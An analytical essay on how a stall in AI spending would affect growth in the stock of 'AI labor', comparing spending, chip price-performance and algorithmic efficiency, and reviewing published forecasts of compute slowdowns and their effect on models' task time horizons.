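If spending didn't stall, AI labor would grow 7.5-fold a year, with purchases growing 2.5-fold and efficiency 3-fold. Over one year, a slowdown in efficiency gains would reduce this growth more than a stall in spending would. AI labor would grow about 3.8-fold if efficiency gains slowed to 1.5-fold while purchases kept growing 2.5-fold, compared with 5.7-fold if spending stalled and efficiency gains continued.

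If spending stops growing but efficiency gains continue at the old rate, AI labor is 24% lower after one year than if spending had kept growing, and two thirds lower after three years.

If spending keeps growing about 1.7-fold a year, it will rise from 1% of world output to 10% in four to five years. If spending stopped growing now, the stock of AI labor after ten years would be about one tenth as large as if spending had first risen to 10% and then leveled off.

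### What each factor could add in ten years

The table compares the three factors over a decade, with spending assumed to rise from 1% to 10% of a world economy that doesn't grow.

| Factor | Assumption | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Rises from 1% to 10% of world output | 10-fold |
| Chip price-performance | Improves 30% a year | 14-fold |
| Chip price-performance | Improves 49% a year | 54-fold |
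| Compute per unit of work | Falls 1.5-fold a year | 58-fold |
| Compute per unit of work | Falls 3-fold a year | 59,000-fold |

In the calculation where spending stops growing, the stock grows 98-fold over ten years. Better chips contribute a factor of 54. The remaining factor of about 1.8 is a one-time gain, as the stock rises from 1.67 to about three times yearly purchases.

At recent rates, spending can contribute more than chips for a few years, but over ten years cheaper chips contribute more, even at the slower of the two estimated rates. Tripling the ceiling on spending, to 30% of world output, would put spending's contribution between the two estimates for chips. Efficiency gains could contribute far more than either, but the 59,000-fold figure is the least certain number in the table.

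The projection extends an efficiency rate estimated from less than two years of prices to a decade, while the 30% rate for chips comes from hardware released over fifteen years. Errors in the efficiency rate also compound much more. Twofold and fivefold yearly gains are both plausible, and over ten years they give about 1,000-fold and 10 million-fold, whereas the two chip rates give totals that differ only by a factor of four.

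The calculation also assumes that the compute needed for an established ability keeps falling at the same pace for ten years. Emberson and Roodman's data show that the cost falls more slowly as an ability ages, and nobody knows how fast it falls after eight or nine years.

The number of workers per chip also looks extreme. Epoch AI's central estimate for OpenAI, 7 million workers in 2025, implies about 14 workers for each H100-equivalent used for inference. A 59,000-fold efficiency gain would raise that to about 850,000 workers of the same ability on the same chip. The starting figure is very uncertain and no known law rules out the result, but developers would have to enormously reduce the computation needed for work that AI can already do.

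If gains in algorithmic efficiency slow to 1.5-fold a year, they total 58-fold over ten years, about the same as chips improving 49% a year. Which of the two adds more to AI labor over a decade therefore depends on whether the compute needed per unit of work can keep falling quickly after spending levels off.

### Published forecasts of a compute slowdown

Most published analyses cover how a slowdown would affect the best AI models rather than the number of AI workers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that companies may sharply cut investment if AI fails to earn enough revenue. The fivefold yearly growth in training compute would then slow substantially, and progress would depend more on algorithms. The report doesn't estimate how much progress would slow.

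*Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay from 2025, estimates that the computing power of the largest training systems was growing 3.55-fold a year, with their cost rising from $4–5 billion in 2024 to $22–28 billion in 2026. On that trend, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030, which the essay considers unlikely unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. Once funding stops rising, growth in computing power falls to 1.4-fold a year, the rate at which computing gets cheaper. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase expected between 2022 and 2028 would then take until about 2050.

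That drop is more abrupt than the one in the stall calculation because each new training system is a single purchase, with no older chips to soften the change. A developer could make the drop more gradual by linking new chips to old ones, but the essay is right that if the budget for new systems stays level, their computing power can grow only as fast as chips get cheaper.

Shrinking profit margins at Nvidia would reduce the slowdown. One estimate, from a reply to a comment on the essay, is that removing them entirely could cut the cost of a whole training system by at most about 60%, which would shorten the 22-year wait by about three years. For AI labor, such a price cut would matter more in the early years. If it came in the first year of a stall, the same budget would buy 2.5 times as much compute on top of the normal improvement in chips, and the stock would grow about 3.2-fold.

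Growth might instead slow gradually. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year between planning a project and deploying the resulting model. Renting a few thousand chips takes almost no time, but building a very large data center takes one to three years, and building a new chip factory takes four to five. Investors also want to see returns from one expansion before they pay for the next. On these assumptions, the first developer with a trillion dollars' worth of compute would appear around 2035 instead of 2030.

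The essay assumed that OpenAI's compute stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year, but OpenAI tripled its data center power in 2025, so longer lead times had not yet slowed its growth. Longer lead times would delay the effects of a stall in spending, because data centers already under construction would keep opening after companies stopped planning larger ones.

### Time horizons and the number of workers

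The most detailed analysis is *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025). A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the software tasks that the model can complete with a given probability. The research organization METR found that the horizon at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill and colleagues ask how much that growth would slow if compute grew more slowly.

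In their model, the time horizon depends on effective training compute, and better algorithms come from experiments:

growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

growth of algorithmic efficiency = (λ/β) × growth of experiment compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective training compute rises 1%, λ measures how strongly experiments speed up progress, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The second equation holds in the long run, after algorithmic progress has adjusted to the pace of experiments. If training and experiment compute grow at the same rate, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to that rate, so it halves if compute growth halves.

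To test whether γ is constant, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share training methods. The logarithm of time horizon rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute over about four orders of magnitude. They estimate that γ is about 0.45, so ten times the training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. They don't consider the test decisive, because it covers only two families and the line flattens somewhat for the largest models.

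They then used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, in which compute grows at roughly its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterward. Under these projections, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the same milestone comes seven years later than the trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them comes after the slowdown. If the length of tasks AI can complete grows faster than the old trend before the slowdown, the delays will be shorter.

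The forecast is sensitive to the flattening found in the largest models. If extra compute has a diminishing effect, the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability lengthens from two years to seven. Including human researchers changes the result less. Halving compute growth while staff numbers keep growing would cut time horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

Under their rule, a spending stall would slow progress more than in their own scenario. They found that OpenAI's research and training compute had grown at nearly the same rate as the time horizon. If that compute grew only as fast as chips improve, 49% a year, horizons would double about every 21 months instead of every seven. The slowdown would be smaller at first because the installed stock of chips responds to spending with a delay. If OpenAI's compute grew as fast as the world's, the doubling time in the first year would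 be about 13 months.

METR was less pessimistic in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It expected that limits on compute would slow the growth of time horizons "somewhat" and that more investment in algorithms would partly offset the slowdown. That is plausible if companies move money from chips to research, but less so if investors withdraw from both. Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiments, rather than human or AI researchers, limit algorithmic progress. If AI researchers can make up for having fewer experiments, Whitfill and colleagues have overestimated the delays.

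Whitfill and colleagues leave out inference compute because a time horizon describes how long a task one model can handle, not how much work all running models can do. A company that moved chips from training to inference would increase its AI labor immediately but slow the growth of its models' time horizon.

Their equation for algorithms is more directly relevant to labor supply. Suppose reductions in the compute needed per unit of work also depend on growth in experiment compute. If compute growth fell from 2.5-fold to 1.49-fold a year, efficiency gains would eventually slow from threefold to about 1.6-fold a year. AI labor would then grow about 2.4-fold a year in the long run, much closer to the second row of the AI labor table than to the first. If chips also stopped improving, efficiency gains would gradually fall to zero.

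Growth in AI labor would slow over a few years. One commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* guessed, with low confidence, that algorithmic progress would take two or three years to fall to half its previous rate if companies stopped adding compute and staff. If efficiency followed that path, AI labor would grow nearly 5.7-fold in the first year of a spending stall and about 2.8-fold in the third.
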